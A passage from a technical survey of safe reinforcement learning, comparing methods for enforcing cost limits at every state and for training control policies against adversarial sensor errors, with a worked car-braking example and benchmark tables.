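With $\eta = 1$, the direction in the example is $(0.15, 0.85)$ when the cost is 0.5 above the limit and $(0.85, 0.15)$ when it is 0.5 below. The second direction deliberately raises the cost, because if every policy with the highest unconstrained reward breaks the limit, the best permitted policy has a cost exactly at the limit. If its cost were lower, mixing in a small enough proportion of a higher-reward policy that breaks the limit would increase the reward while keeping the cost within the limit. In a test on PointGoal, BSPG achieved a higher reward than CRPO and another projection method, whose costs both settled well below the limit.

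The pull toward the limit is harmful when the best policy's cost is below it. At a reward maximum within the limit, $g_r$ is zero and only the pull remains, so BSPG raises the cost for no benefit. Safe gradient flow avoids this because its multiplier can't be negative. BSPG also turns the limit into a target, so if a designer allows a mean crash cost of 0.1 as a margin for error, the policy will use all of it as long as crashing more earns more reward.

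### CCPO's results and the missing cost limits

In Hao and colleagues' braking test, described earlier, only CCPO and CPO always stopped safely. CCPO's average gap to the optimum was 1.05%, compared with 39.44% for CPO. PPO with a Lagrange multiplier, P3O and a projection method called CUP each failed from at least one of the 15 starting states. Every method had the same run length and 1,600 updates. In a further evaluation, CCPO had no violations, an average gap of 1.42% and a worst gap of 4.90%.

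They then trained on four navigation tasks from *Safety-Gymnasium* with five random seeds each. The table shows the share of episodes with a violation and then the return, averaged over the last tenth of training. It includes FRI, an earlier method that also learns which states are feasible but uses a yes-or-no violation signal.

| Method | PointGoal | CarGoal | DoggoGoal | RacecarGoal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
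| CCPO | 4.91%, 23.7 | 0.48%, 28.6 | 0.30%, 25.1 | 4.49%, 13.9 |
| CPO | 50.17%, 22.4 | 46.89%, 12.7 | 4.79%, 25.7 | 26.12%, 17.7 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 46.50%, 19.3 | 48.47%, 25.8 | 3.29%, 21.9 | 17.63%, 3.3 |
| PCRPO | 42.79%, 22.0 | 11.88%, 24.9 | 16.82%, 8.8 | 6.62%, 15.2 |
| FRI | 4.78%, 18.1 | 6.56%, 30.7 | 8.29%, 10.1 | 83.55%, 25.9 |

The differences are large, but Hao et al. don't state the cost limits they gave the other methods. CCPO has no limit and is optimized to keep reducing risk, whereas CPO and PPO-Lagrangian stop reducing cost once they meet their limit. Belouadah et al. and Hazra et al. both used a limit of 25 per episode on this benchmark. If Hao et al. did the same, the other methods were trained on a looser problem, in which a policy may enter a hazard in every episode as long as the average cost stays below 25.

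The violation rates fit this explanation. If a violation means any contact with a hazard, a limit of 25 permits many of them. If it means an episode cost above the limit, a policy whose average cost is at the limit would exceed it in about half its episodes, provided costs are spread evenly around the average. CPO and PPO-Lagrangian had violation rates between 46% and 51% on PointGoal and CarGoal. In Belouadah and colleagues' tests with a limit of 25, PPO-Lagrangian had an average cost of 26.8 on CarGoal and a return of 27.7, not far from the return of 25.8 here. The similar returns don't prove the explanation, because CPO's return on the same task was 26.7 in their tests and only 12.7 here, so the two set-ups must differ in other ways.

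The remaining rows hint at why CCPO did well. PCRPO projects gradients but uses ordinary expected cost, while FRI learns feasibility but doesn't project. On PointGoal, FRI had about as few violations as CCPO, and PCRPO had nearly nine times as many, which suggests that learning feasibility mattered more than projecting gradients. On RacecarGoal the order reverses, with 83.55% for FRI and 6.62% for PCRPO. FRI also uses a different training algorithm, so neither comparison isolates one cause. A more informative experiment would train CPO and PPO-Lagrangian on the CAF with a limit close to zero, and run CCPO's projection on ordinary cost.

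## Enforcing the constraint at every state

Most of the update rules above keep an average cost within a limit, and many do so with a single multiplier. A state-wise constraint imposes a separate limit at every state, but a single multiplier weights them all equally. Researchers have tried three remedies: tracking the largest cost so far, predicting the worst future violation, and learning a separate multiplier for each state.

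### Why one multiplier doesn't fit every state

Suppose the car starts 15 m from the obstacle, at 10 m/s in 99% of runs and at 12 m/s in the other 1%. The policy chooses one braking strength $a$ for each starting speed $v$, and the simulation lets the car roll past the obstacle. The car takes $10v/a$ steps to stop, so a reward of $-a^2$ per step adds up to $-10va$. We measure danger by the overshoot, $v^2/(2a) - 15$, which is negative when the car stops short. With a multiplier $\lambda$, the best braking for each speed maximises

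$$-10va - \lambda\Big(\frac{v^2}{2a} - 15\Big), \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad a = \sqrt{\lambda v/20}.$$

| Multiplier | Stopping distance from 10 m/s | Stopping distance from 12 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 22.4 for both speeds | 14.95 m | 19.7 m |
| 38.4 for both speeds | 11.4 m | 15 m |
| 22.2 for the slower car, 38.4 for the faster | 15 m | 15 m |

A multiplier of 22.4 brings the average overshoot to zero, but the faster car still ends up 4.7 m past the obstacle. Raising the multiplier to 38.4 stops the faster car in time but makes the slower one brake 31% harder than it needs to. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a general pattern, in which policies trained with one multiplier tend to be too cautious in safe regions and remain unsafe in hazardous ones.

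The trouble in this example arises partly because the danger measure gives credit for spare distance. If negative values were set to zero, any multiplier of at least 38.4 would stop both cars exactly at the obstacle. But in practice, training uses a learned critic that predicts some cost even in safe states, and a high multiplier magnifies those errors everywhere.

Ma, Guan and colleagues (2021), in *Feasible Actor-Critic*, found a similar gap between the average and individual cases in a simulated navigation task. They allowed unsafe actions in at most 10% of steps. PPO with a single multiplier averaged 9.8% unsafe steps, but 47 of its 100 test episodes exceeded the limit.

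### Turning a maximum into a sum

If the largest cost in a run is within the limit, so is the cost at every step. But critics and most policy updates work with sums of costs, and a maximum is not a sum. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization*, solve this by adding one number to the state, the largest cost so far, $M_t$. Their method, SCPO, then replaces each step's cost $c_t$ with the amount by which it raises that maximum:

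$$D_t = \max(c_t - M_t,\, 0), \qquad M_{t+1} = M_t + D_t.$$

At the first step, the increment is simply the cost. The table shows a run of five steps.

| Step | Cost | Largest cost before this step | Increment | Largest cost from this step on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | none | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.4 |

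The increments add up to 0.9, the largest cost in the run, while the costs themselves add up to 2.1.

The critic needs $M_t$ as an input because the amount a cost adds depends on the largest earlier cost. The cost of 0.4 at step 5 adds nothing here, but it would add 0.2 if the largest earlier cost had been 0.2. SCPO does not discount the increments, because a discounted sum would not equal the maximum. It therefore applies to runs of limited length.

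SCPO limits the expected sum of increments to $w$ and updates the policy within a trust region, much as CPO does. For runs of $n$ steps, each update must satisfy

$$J_D(\pi_k) + \mathbb{E}\big[A_D^{\pi_k}\big] + 2n\,\epsilon_D\sqrt{\delta/2} \;\le\; w.$$

The first two terms predict the new policy's expected maximum from the old policy's runs. The third allows for error in that prediction. Here $\delta$ and $\epsilon_D$ have the same meaning as in CPO's bound, applied to the increments. An update that exactly satisfies this condition keeps the expected maximum within the limit. But the allowance can be large. With $\delta = 0.01$, it is $5.7\,\epsilon_D$ for a 40-step run of the car and $141\,\epsilon_D$ for a 1,000-step run. When approximation errors leave no update that satisfies the condition, SCPO takes a recovery step, as CPO does.

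The critic for the increments is hard to train because most of its training targets can be zero. Every increment after the largest cost is zero, and a network that always predicts zero then has a small average error. Zhao and colleagues discard zero targets until they no longer outnumber the nonzero ones. On a simulated drone, this raised the reward and brought the cost close to zero. Duplicating the nonzero targets instead gave no promising results.

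Zhao and colleagues gave every constrained method a cost limit of zero, so their experiments avoid the doubt about limits in the CCPO comparison. SCPO's average episode cost came close to zero on simple robots and on simulated four-legged and two-legged walkers, while the costs of CPO, Lagrangian methods and others stayed higher.

SCPO still averages over runs. In the car example, a crash incurs its whole cost in one step, so the maximum cost in any step of a run equals the run's total cost. The policy that always brakes at 4 m/s² therefore satisfies a limit of 0.1, as it did under the ordinary CMDP, although it crashes in 1% of runs.

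### From an expected maximum to a probable one

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization*, add the variance to the constraint. If $\mu$ and $V$ are the mean and variance of the largest cost in a run, their method, ASCPO, requires

$$\mu + kV \le w.$$

The guarantee comes from setting $x = kV$ in Cantelli's inequality, given earlier, which shows that the largest cost exceeds $\mu + kV$ with probability at most $1/(1 + k^2V)$. For the car that brakes at 4 m/s², the variance is 0.24, so $k = 20.4$ gives 99% confidence. The left-hand side of the constraint is then 4.9, which equals the impact speed, so the policy violates the constraint for any limit below that speed.

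The confidence depends on the variance, which changes during training. If the variance falls to a hundredth of its value and $k$ stays at 20.4, the guaranteed confidence drops from 99% to 50%. Zhao and colleagues state their guarantee in terms of the smallest variance of any policy, which they assume is positive. The Cantelli constraint of Tangri and Calliess avoids this dependence because it multiplies the standard deviation instead of the variance.

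ASCPO must also predict the variance of a policy that hasn't yet run. It splits this variance into the average variance among runs from the same start and the variance between the averages of different starts, and derives an upper bound for each. In the car example, runs from the same start are identical, so all the variance comes from the difference between slow and fast starts. Both bounds contain maxima over all states, which a trainer can only estimate from sampled states.

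### Predicting the worst violation ahead

The last column of the five-step table shows the largest cost still to come. A critic that learns this quantity can predict a violation before it happens, without needing the history of the run. The idea comes from reachability analysis, a branch of control theory that determines the states from which a system can stay safe.

Yu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, write the constraint as $h(s) \le 0$ and define the *safety value* of a state as the largest $h$ on the path from it. If each action leads to one definite next state $s'$, the safety value satisfies the recursion

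$$V_h^\pi(s) = \max\big\{h(s),\; V_h^\pi(s')\big\}.$$

For the car, $h = -d$. If it starts 15 m from the obstacle at 12 m/s and brakes at 4 m/s², it stops 3 m past the obstacle, so the safety value is already +3 at the start. From 10 m/s it stops 2.5 m short, and the safety value is −2.5. The policy's feasible set is exactly the set of states with a safety value of zero or less.

*Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey, argues against using cost thresholds that designers have to choose for each environment. A reachability constraint avoids this choice because its limit is always zero.

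The recursion alone does not determine the safety value. For a car parked 2.5 m from the obstacle, it becomes $V = \max\{-2.5, V\}$, which holds for any $V$ of at least −2.5, so training could leave a wrong prediction in place. Yu and colleagues therefore train the critic towards a discounted target:

$$(1-\gamma)\,h(s) + \gamma\max\big\{h(s),\; V_h(s')\big\}.$$

The parked car now has the unique value −2.5, but the discount gives weight to the safe states that come before a violation. For the car that overshoots by 3 m, $\gamma = 0.99$ gives a starting value of +1.2, which still marks the start as unsafe. With $\gamma = 0.95$ the value is −3.8, so even a critic that has learned its target perfectly classifies the start as safe. The discount therefore has to be close enough to 1 for the time scale of the task.

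Yu and colleagues maximise reward from starting states where safety is possible, subject to $V_h \le 0$, and minimise the worst violation from the others. Because these two groups of states aren't known in advance, their method learns a multiplier for each state and caps it. Where no policy is safe, the safety value $V_h$ stays positive and the multiplier rises to the cap, so reward hardly matters there.

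They compared the learned feasible set with a numerical solution on a system much like the car, with limits on position, speed and acceleration, and the two matched closely. They also trained a simulated quadrotor to follow a circle while staying between two altitudes. After training, the quadrotor never broke the limits and followed the allowed part of the circle accurately. A controller based on barrier functions, which are explained in a later section, was equally safe but only flew horizontally.

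However, the reachability method explores the edge of the feasible set during training, and Yu and colleagues report that this causes more violations early on. In the terms used in Zhao and colleagues' earlier survey, the method aims for safety after convergence, not during training.

Random outcomes cause a further problem. Suppose an action has a 1% chance of leading to a violation of 5 m and a 99% chance of leaving a margin of 1 m. The average of the two safety values is −0.94, so a critic trained on averages reports a safe action. *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) handles random outcomes with a method called RESPO, which estimates the probability $\phi$ of ever violating the constraint. This probability has its own recursion:

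$$\phi^\pi(s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s \text{ violates the constraint},\\ \mathbb{E}\big[\phi^\pi(s')\big] & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

For the action above, $\phi$ is 1% if the margin of 1 m lasts.

RESPO also changes the objective outside the feasible set, where it minimises the discounted sum of violations instead of the worst violation. The worst violation is the same whether the agent stays 1 m past a boundary forever or for one step, so minimising it does not reward a quick return to safety. With $\gamma = 0.95$, the discounted sum is 20 in the first case and 1 in the second. Under some assumptions, minimising the sum guarantees that the agent returns to the feasible set whenever a return is possible.

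### A multiplier for every state

The third remedy replaces the number $\lambda$ with a network $\lambda(s)$. Ma and colleagues introduced this in feasible actor-critic, or FAC, which trains the policy and the multiplier network against each other on

$$\max_\lambda\,\min_\pi\;\; \mathbb{E}_s\big[-V_R^\pi(s) + \lambda(s)\,\big(V_C^\pi(s) - b\big)\big].$$

Here $V_R$ and $V_C$ are the expected discounted reward and cost from state $s$. The multiplier rises where the predicted cost is above $b$ and falls where it is below. *SafeRL-Kit* (2022), a software toolkit for safe driving, uses a softplus output to keep the multiplier positive.

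FAC limits the expected cost from each starting state separately, which is weaker than limiting the cost of each step. In the navigation tests, the limit $b$ was 10. With a discount factor of 0.99, a policy that takes unsafe actions in 10% of its steps meets this limit.

The multiplier at each state also indicates how hard the limit is to meet there. In theory, it is zero where the policy meets the limit with a margin, positive and finite where the limit restricts the policy, and grows without bound where no policy can meet the limit. In practice, Ma and colleagues treated any value above 2 as infinite. In one episode, the multiplier exceeded 2 while the robot's path was obstructed by moving blocks, and fell after they moved away.

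The table shows the average return and the number of dangerous test episodes out of 100, meaning those with more than 10% unsafe actions.

| Method | PointButton return | PointButton dangerous episodes | CarGoal return | CarGoal dangerous episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAC | 17.1 | 3 | 7.5 | 8 |
| CPO | 25.7 | 73 | 18.6 | 77 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 18.8 | 52 | 12.5 | 69 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 20.5 | 66 | 11.0 | 47 |

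FAC was much safer on these tasks but earned less reward. On average, only about 6% of its actions were unsafe, well below the limit, compared with 9.8% to 16.7% for the other methods. Some of the safety improvement may therefore come from this lower average rather than from the separate multipliers. Running the single-multiplier methods with a limit of 6% would show how much the separate multipliers contributed.

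Ma and colleagues also prove, under convexity assumptions, that limits on every state allow at least as much reward as a limit on the average. But they also prove that, when every starting state is feasible, any policy that meets the state-wise limits meets the average one. The best reward under state-wise limits then can't be higher, so both results can hold only if the best reward is the same under either kind of limit. FAC's lower returns in navigation suggest that state-wise limits do reduce reward there.

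### Why multiplier networks oscillate

A multiplier network has the same delay as a single multiplier. Another problem is that changing the network's parameters to raise the multiplier in one state also changes it in others.

Suppose the network is $\lambda(v) = w_0 + w_1(v-10)/2$ and only the 12 m/s start breaks its limit, by 1. With a step size of 1, the multiplier at 12 m/s should rise by 1 and the multiplier at 10 m/s should stay the same. Gradient ascent on the parameters instead raises both $w_0$ and $w_1$ by 1. This raises the multiplier at 12 m/s by 2 and the one at 10 m/s by 1, even though the 10 m/s start does not break its limit.

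Zhang and colleagues describe two consequences. The network can penalise safe states near hazards too heavily. Also, when a policy starts to avoid a dangerous region, that region gradually disappears from the training data, so later updates can erase the penalty that kept the policy away. Ma and colleagues had tried to stabilise training by updating the multipliers less often and starting them only once the cost was near its limit, but they still listed oscillation among FAC's limitations.

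### Adding a quadratic penalty and fitting the multipliers

Zhang and colleagues' method, ALaM, changes both the policy's objective and the way the multipliers learn. Let $F(x)$ be the predicted future cost from state $x$, which should be at most zero. The policy minimises

$$-J_R(\pi) + \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\frac{1}{2\rho}\Big(\max\big(0,\;\lambda(x)+\rho F(x)\big)^2 - \lambda(x)^2\Big)\Big].$$

The derivative of this expression weights the cost gradient in each state by $\max(0, \lambda(x) + \rho F(x))$. If the multiplier $\lambda(x)$ is 1, the penalty factor $\rho$ is 2 and the predicted cost $F(x)$ is 0.3, the weight is 1.6 before the multiplier network has changed. The $\rho F(x)$ term works like the proportional term in a PID controller, with a separate correction for each state.

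After a round of policy updates, ALaM calculates the value that each multiplier should now have:

$$\lambda_{\text{target}}(x) = \max\big(0,\;\lambda(x) + \rho F(x)\big).$$

It then trains the multiplier network by regression, reducing the squared difference between its output and this target. In the two-speed example, the target is 1 above the current multiplier at 12 m/s and equal to it at 10 m/s, and the network can fit both by raising only $w_1$. A large network will not fit every target exactly, but regression, unlike gradient ascent, also penalises unwanted changes at the other sampled states.

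In the experiments, Zhang and colleagues updated the multipliers once every 200 policy steps, taking five small regression steps each time. They raised $\rho$ by 1% whenever violations were too large, up to a maximum of 5. Their convergence proof assumes that the problem is convex in the policy. The section on convergence proofs examines this assumption.

They also relaxed the constraint from $F(x) \le 0$ to $F(x) \le 0.1$ to avoid excessive caution. Without this tolerance, $\lambda(x)$ could rise but never fall, as with a single multiplier, because costs are never negative. With it, the multiplier for a perfectly safe state can fall by up to 0.5 per update when $\rho = 5$.

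If each unsafe step has a cost of 1, a tolerance of 0.1 allows a 10% chance of an immediate unsafe step. With the paper's discount of 0.99, a starting state also meets the limit if an unsafe step is certain to occur 230 steps later. Training also samples later states, and those just before the unsafe step exceed the limit, so training still pushes the policy to avoid that step. But a policy can meet the relaxed constraint in every state and still violate the original one.

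### What the ALaM experiments measured

Zhang and colleagues combined ALaM with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that reuses past data, and trained the combination on eight *Safety-Gymnasium* tasks with five random seeds each. The robots had to move under a speed limit, reach goals, circle within boundaries or press buttons among hazards. The baselines included SAC with a single multiplier, SAC with PID, SAC with a FAC-style multiplier network, P3O and CRPO.

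ALaM had the best overall combination of return and cost, and its training curves fluctuated much less than those of the FAC-style network. When a further test kept the quadratic penalty but replaced regression with gradient ascent, training was less stable and the results were worse, so the penalty alone doesn't explain the improvement. The comparison did not include SCPO, ASCPO or Yu and colleagues' method, so it doesn't show whether a multiplier network works better than the other two remedies.

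The results are average episode returns and costs over the last tenth of training. For the overall comparison, Zhang and colleagues rescaled the costs on each task so that the lowest among the methods became 0 and the highest 1. A method that scores 0 is therefore safer than the others but could still be far from safe.

Even without rescaling, the average episode cost does not show whether a policy meets a state-wise constraint, because a low average can include rare bad episodes. The average also depends on how long episodes last. On a simulated humanoid, SCPO had the lowest share of unsafe steps but a higher episode cost than several other methods, because it took longer routes around the hazards.

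For SCPO, Zhao and colleagues plotted the largest cost in each episode, averaged over all the episodes in a round of training. This averaging can hide a single bad episode. FAC's count of dangerous episodes is more informative because it shows how often individual episodes break the limit.

Zhang and colleagues also mapped ALaM's multipliers at different positions and speeds, including speeds the robot rarely reached in training. Around obstacles, the multipliers rose with speed, as they should, since a faster robot takes longer to brake. The FAC-style network gave almost the same high multiplier everywhere at high speed. These maps show where the network predicts danger but not how the policy behaves there. Testing that requires starting the policy in those states and recording the largest cost, as Hao and colleagues did for emergency braking with just 15 starting states.

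## Training against the worst inputs and the worst dynamics

The methods so far train a policy on accurate measurements and one set of dynamics. Such a policy can stop the car from every starting state and still crash when the sensor reads 3 m too long or the road is wet. *Adversarial training* searches for such conditions and trains the policy on them.

It consists of two nested searches. In the inner search, an *adversary* looks for the observation error, or the dynamics, that makes the current policy's cost as high as possible within set bounds. In the outer search, the trainer updates the policy to lower the cost under those conditions. The adversary then searches again, because the new policy may have a different weakness. For observation errors, let $\nu(s)$ be what the policy observes when the true state is $s$, let $\pi\circ\nu$ be the policy acting on those observations, and let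 $\epsilon$ be the largest error allowed. The problem is then

$$\max_\pi\; J_R(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \max_{\nu:\;\|\nu(s)-s\|\le\epsilon} J_C(\pi\circ\nu)\;\le\; b.$$

The earlier car drives at 10 m/s and brakes fully at a measured distance of 11 m. The inner search finds the harmful error, a reading 3 m too long. The outer search can then raise the threshold to 13 m, so that the car always brakes by a true distance of 10 m and stops in time. This makes the car more cautious, so it now stops 3 m short of the obstacle when the sensor is accurate and 6 m short when the sensor reads 3 m too short.

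### Searching for the worst observation

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, applied this idea to safety constraints. Their adversary uses a cost critic $Q_C(s,a)$. It starts from the true observation, $o^0 = s$, and repeats the step

$$o^{k+1} = \text{Proj}\Big[\,o^k + \eta\,\nabla_{o}\,Q_C\big(s,\pi(o)\big)\Big|_{o=o^k}\Big].$$

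By the chain rule, this gradient is the change in the action per unit of observation, multiplied by the change in predicted cost per unit of action. Suppose the car brakes 0.5 m/s² less for every extra metre it measures, and the critic's predicted cost falls by 0.2 for every extra m/s² of braking. Each metre of overestimate then adds 0.1 to the predicted cost. With a step size of $\eta = 10$, the first step adds 1 m to the reading. If the slopes stay the same, the third step reaches the 3 m bound, and the projection, Proj, prevents any further increase.

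The policy receives the false observation, but the critic receives the true state, because the true distance determines whether the car crashes. (Liu and colleagues' appendix has a minus sign before the gradient, which would search for the least harmful observation.) The full training loop has four steps:

1. Run the policy. At every time step the adversary searches for a harmful observation, the policy acts on it, and the environment moves on from the true state.
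2. Update the policy and the multiplier on these runs. Liu and colleagues used PPO with a PID multiplier.
3. Update the critics. PPO does not normally train a critic that takes the action as an input, so the adversary needs its own.
4. Increase the allowed error slightly, until it reaches $\epsilon$. A strong adversary at the start could keep the policy from exploring.

If the inner search were exact, a policy that met the limit against this adversary would meet it for every error within the bounds, but the gradient search can stop at a local maximum, and the critic in the formula can be wrong. The critic also predicts the cost as if later observations will be accurate. The adversary therefore chooses each error as if it were the last, but the worst case may need a planned series of errors.

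### Why an adversary that raises reward causes violations

Liu and colleagues study problems with policies they call *tempting*, which earn more reward than the best permitted policy. Every tempting policy therefore breaks the limit.

As the discussion of BSPG showed, the best permitted policy in such a problem has an expected cost exactly at the limit, since otherwise using a tempting policy on a few runs would earn more reward. Any error that raises the expected cost therefore breaks the constraint.

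This suggests a second adversary, which replaces $Q_C$ with the reward critic and looks for the observation that raises reward most. If it pushes the reward above that of the best permitted policy, the resulting behaviour is tempting and must break the limit. In the car example the reward favours gentle braking, so this adversary also overstates the distance. It is also hard to detect, because the robot seems to be doing better than usual to an operator who monitors only the reward.

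The argument holds only if the adversary can raise the reward that far. It also does not establish how large the violation will be.

### How smoothness limits the damage

A policy is less vulnerable if small errors change its actions only slightly. Let the *total variation* $D_{TV}$ between two sets of action probabilities be the amount of probability that has to move to turn one into the other. The policy has smoothness constant $L$ if

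$$D_{TV}\big(\pi(\cdot|s'),\,\pi(\cdot|s)\big)\le L\,\|s'-s\|.$$

Liu and colleagues first limit the harm from one false observation, with accurate ones afterwards. The extra cost is the change in each action's probability times the cost that follows the action, summed over actions. The absolute changes in probability add up to at most $2L\epsilon$. If a step costs at most $C_m$ and the chance of entering an unsafe state next is at most $p_s$ for any action, the cost that follows is at most $p_sC_m$ for the next step plus $\gamma C_m/(1-\gamma)$ for all later ones. Therefore

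$$\text{extra cost}\;\le\; 2L\epsilon\Big(p_sC_m+\frac{\gamma C_m}{1-\gamma}\Big).$$

With $L = 1$, $\epsilon = 0.05$, $C_m = 1$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $p_s = 0.1$, the bound is $0.1 \times (0.1 + 99) \approx 9.9$. The highest discounted cost is 100, so one bad reading can add at most a tenth of that. The factor of 2 is unnecessary, because any probability added to some actions is taken from others and costs are never negative. Without it, the bound is about 5.

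Nearly all of the bound comes from the 99, which is based on the assumption that every step after one wrong action is unsafe. Lowering $p_s$ from 0.1 to zero reduces the bound only from 9.91 to 9.90, although Liu and colleagues read the $p_s$ term as a reason to keep a distance from unsafe states. Knowledge of the task can reduce the bound far more. For example, if a crash ends the run and costs 1, the cost after any action is at most 1, and the same argument gives a bound of 0.1.

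For an adversary that alters every observation in a run, they prove

$$J_C(\pi\circ\nu)\le b+2L\epsilon C_m\Big(\frac{1}{1-\gamma}+\frac{4\gamma L\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big)\Big(\max_s p_s+\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\Big).$$

With the same numbers, the right-hand side exceeds the limit by about 20,600, so the bound is useless because the cost cannot exceed 100. The bound falls below 100 only if $L\epsilon$ is less than about 0.0025, a twentieth of its value here.

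The smoothness constant also depends on how random the policy is. If the policy always picks a single braking strength, even a tiny change in that strength moves all of the probability, so $D_{TV}$ jumps to 1. If the policy adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 m/s², shifting the average braking by 0.1 m/s² moves 4% of the probability. With a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s², the same shift moves 38%.

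### What the experiments found

Liu and colleagues trained a simulated car, drone and four-legged "ant" on two tasks. In Run, the robots earn reward for speed and incur cost when they exceed a speed limit or leave a corridor. In Circle, they earn reward for following a circle that extends beyond the permitted area. The cost limit was 5 per episode, and the largest error was 0.05 for the car and 0.025 for the others. Each result averages 50 episodes for each of five random seeds.

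A policy from ordinary constrained training looked safe until its observations became inaccurate. On Car-Run, its average cost was 0.16 with accurate observations, but rose to 184 in episodes of 200 steps under both the cost-maximising and the reward-maximising adversary. The reward-maximising adversary also raised the reward from 561 to 625. Random errors of the same size gave a cost of only 17. An adversary that minimised reward caused no violations, so testing with attacks designed for ordinary reinforcement learning would have missed the problem.

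The boundary argument only partly explains these results, because this policy's cost was far below its limit of 5, yet a small error made it speed almost all the time. On Car-Circle, the reward-maximising adversary lowered the reward from 447 to 296 and still raised the cost from 1.3 to 89. The proof does not cover that case, because the attacked policy was no longer tempting.

The table compares ordinary training with adversarial training. "Attacked cost" is the highest average cost under any of five attacks: random errors, the two adversaries above, and two versions of an attack that changes the action probabilities as much as possible.

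| Task | Ordinary: reward without attack | Ordinary: attacked cost | Trained against cost-maximiser: reward without attack | Attacked cost | Trained against reward-maximiser: reward without attack | Attacked cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 561 | 184 | 506 | 0.02 | 498 | 0.04 |
| Drone-Run | 346 | 79 | 263 | 13.5 | 226 | 6.6 |
| Ant-Run | 703 | 121 | 615 | 5.3 | 596 | 1.6 |
| Car-Circle | 447 | 89 | 270 | 9.0 | 275 | 2.2 |
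| Drone-Circle | 707 | 42 | 310 | 11.2 | 358 | 12.3 |
| Ant-Circle | 187 | 81 | 122 | 9.0 | 123 | 5.7 |

Adversarial training greatly reduced the cost under attack, but the cost often stayed above 5. Policies trained against the cost-maximiser stayed within the limit under every attack on only one task, while those trained against the reward-maximiser did so on three. The loss of reward ranged from about a tenth on Car-Run to more than half on Drone-Circle. Training on random errors helped much less, leaving the cost under attack at 184 on Car-Run.

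The results also show that the inner search was weak. No error within the bounds can cause a higher cost than the true cost-maximising one. Yet on Drone-Run, the policy trained against the cost-maximiser had a cost of 3.0 under that adversary and 13.5 under the reward-maximiser, so the gradient search must have missed much worse errors. Liu and colleagues believe that the relative strength of the two adversaries depends heavily on the quality of the learned critics. A cost critic has little to learn from when the policy almost never incurs a cost, so it is safer to run both adversaries and keep the worse result.

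Three other constrained training methods had the same vulnerability. For one of them, CVPO, the cost on Car-Circle rose from 0.02 with accurate observations to 98 when the cost-maximiser altered them.

### Errors that persist over time

An adversary that chooses each error freely can make a sensor read 3 m too long at one step and 3 m too short at the next. Real sensors more often drift. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *TCRL*, limit how much the error $p_t$ may change between steps:

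$$\|p_t-p_{t-1}\|\le\bar\epsilon_t,\qquad \bar\epsilon_t=\bar\epsilon_{t-1}+\alpha\,\|p_{t-1}\|.$$

The permitted change grows during the run, so the errors can become larger and faster.

Suppose the car's sensor error can grow by only 1 m per second, up to 3 m, and the car brakes fully at a measured distance of 11 m. If the car starts 15 m away at 10 m/s, the error is only 0.4 m when braking begins, and the car stops 0.6 m short of the obstacle. If it starts 45 m away, the error reaches 3 m, and the car crashes at 4.5 m/s as before. Limiting how fast the error can grow weakens the adversary on short runs, which could let a designer avoid some unnecessary caution.

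Every drifting error that stays within $\epsilon$ is also one a free adversary could choose, so a policy that is truly safe against the free adversary is also safe against drifting errors. Training specifically for drift can improve safety only because the search for the free adversary's worst errors is imperfect.

Xu and colleagues replace the explicit adversary with a critic that predicts the worst-case cost. They first calculate $\Omega(s)$, the set of actions that the policy might take in state $s$ for any error within the bounds, by passing a range of inputs through the network instead of one. The critic then learns

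$$\underline{Q}_C(s,a)=c(s,a)+\gamma\;\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\max_{a'\in\Omega(s')}\underline{Q}_C(s',a')\Big].$$

This critic, unlike the ordinary one, assumes that harmful errors continue for the rest of the run. (The training loss in the paper has a minimum where the maximum should be, so as written it would predict the best case.) The policy's worst predicted cost must stay within the limit. Two further constraints make the rewards less correlated over time and keep their spread from changing suddenly, so that an attacker cannot easily exploit patterns in them.

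They compared TCRL with Liu and colleagues' method, which trains against the cost-maximiser. The table shows average episode costs under that adversary and under a new drifting adversary that tries to lower reward as well as raise cost.

| Task | Adversarial training, cost-maximiser | Adversarial training, drifting | TCRL, cost-maximiser | TCRL, drifting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball-Circle | 8.6 | 25.3 | 15.6 | 3.8 |
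| Ball-Run | 4.6 | 29.3 | 6.6 | 1.6 |
| Car-Circle | 2.7 | 2.8 | 7.6 | 2.4 |
| Car-Run | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.18 |

Each method did better against the kind of attack it was built for. The drifting adversary uses the same type of worst-case cost network as TCRL, which may favour TCRL. On all four tasks, TCRL's cost was higher under the plain cost-maximiser than under the drifting adversary, so the drifting adversary wasn't its worst case. The worst-case critic seems to matter, since removing it raised the cost under drifting errors from 3.8 to 17.5 on Ball-Circle and from 1.6 to 27.6 on Ball-Run. But the critic's estimate of cost is learned, and a regression error can make it too low.

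### Smoothness as a constraint

A *smoothness regulariser* trains the policy to react similarly to similar observations. It adds a penalty to the training loss:

$$\text{loss}+\lambda\;\mathbb{E}_s\Big[\max_{\|o-s\|\le\epsilon} D\big(\pi(\cdot|s),\,\pi(\cdot|o)\big)\Big],$$

where $D$ measures the difference between the action probabilities. Range calculations like those in TCRL give an upper bound on this maximum, so the trainer doesn't need to collect any runs under attack.

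Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a fixed weight $\lambda$ is a Lagrange multiplier that never adjusts. They limit the loss of return under attack to a chosen share of the normal return, say 20%, and let $\lambda$ rise when the estimated loss exceeds this tolerance. The estimate comes from a bound:

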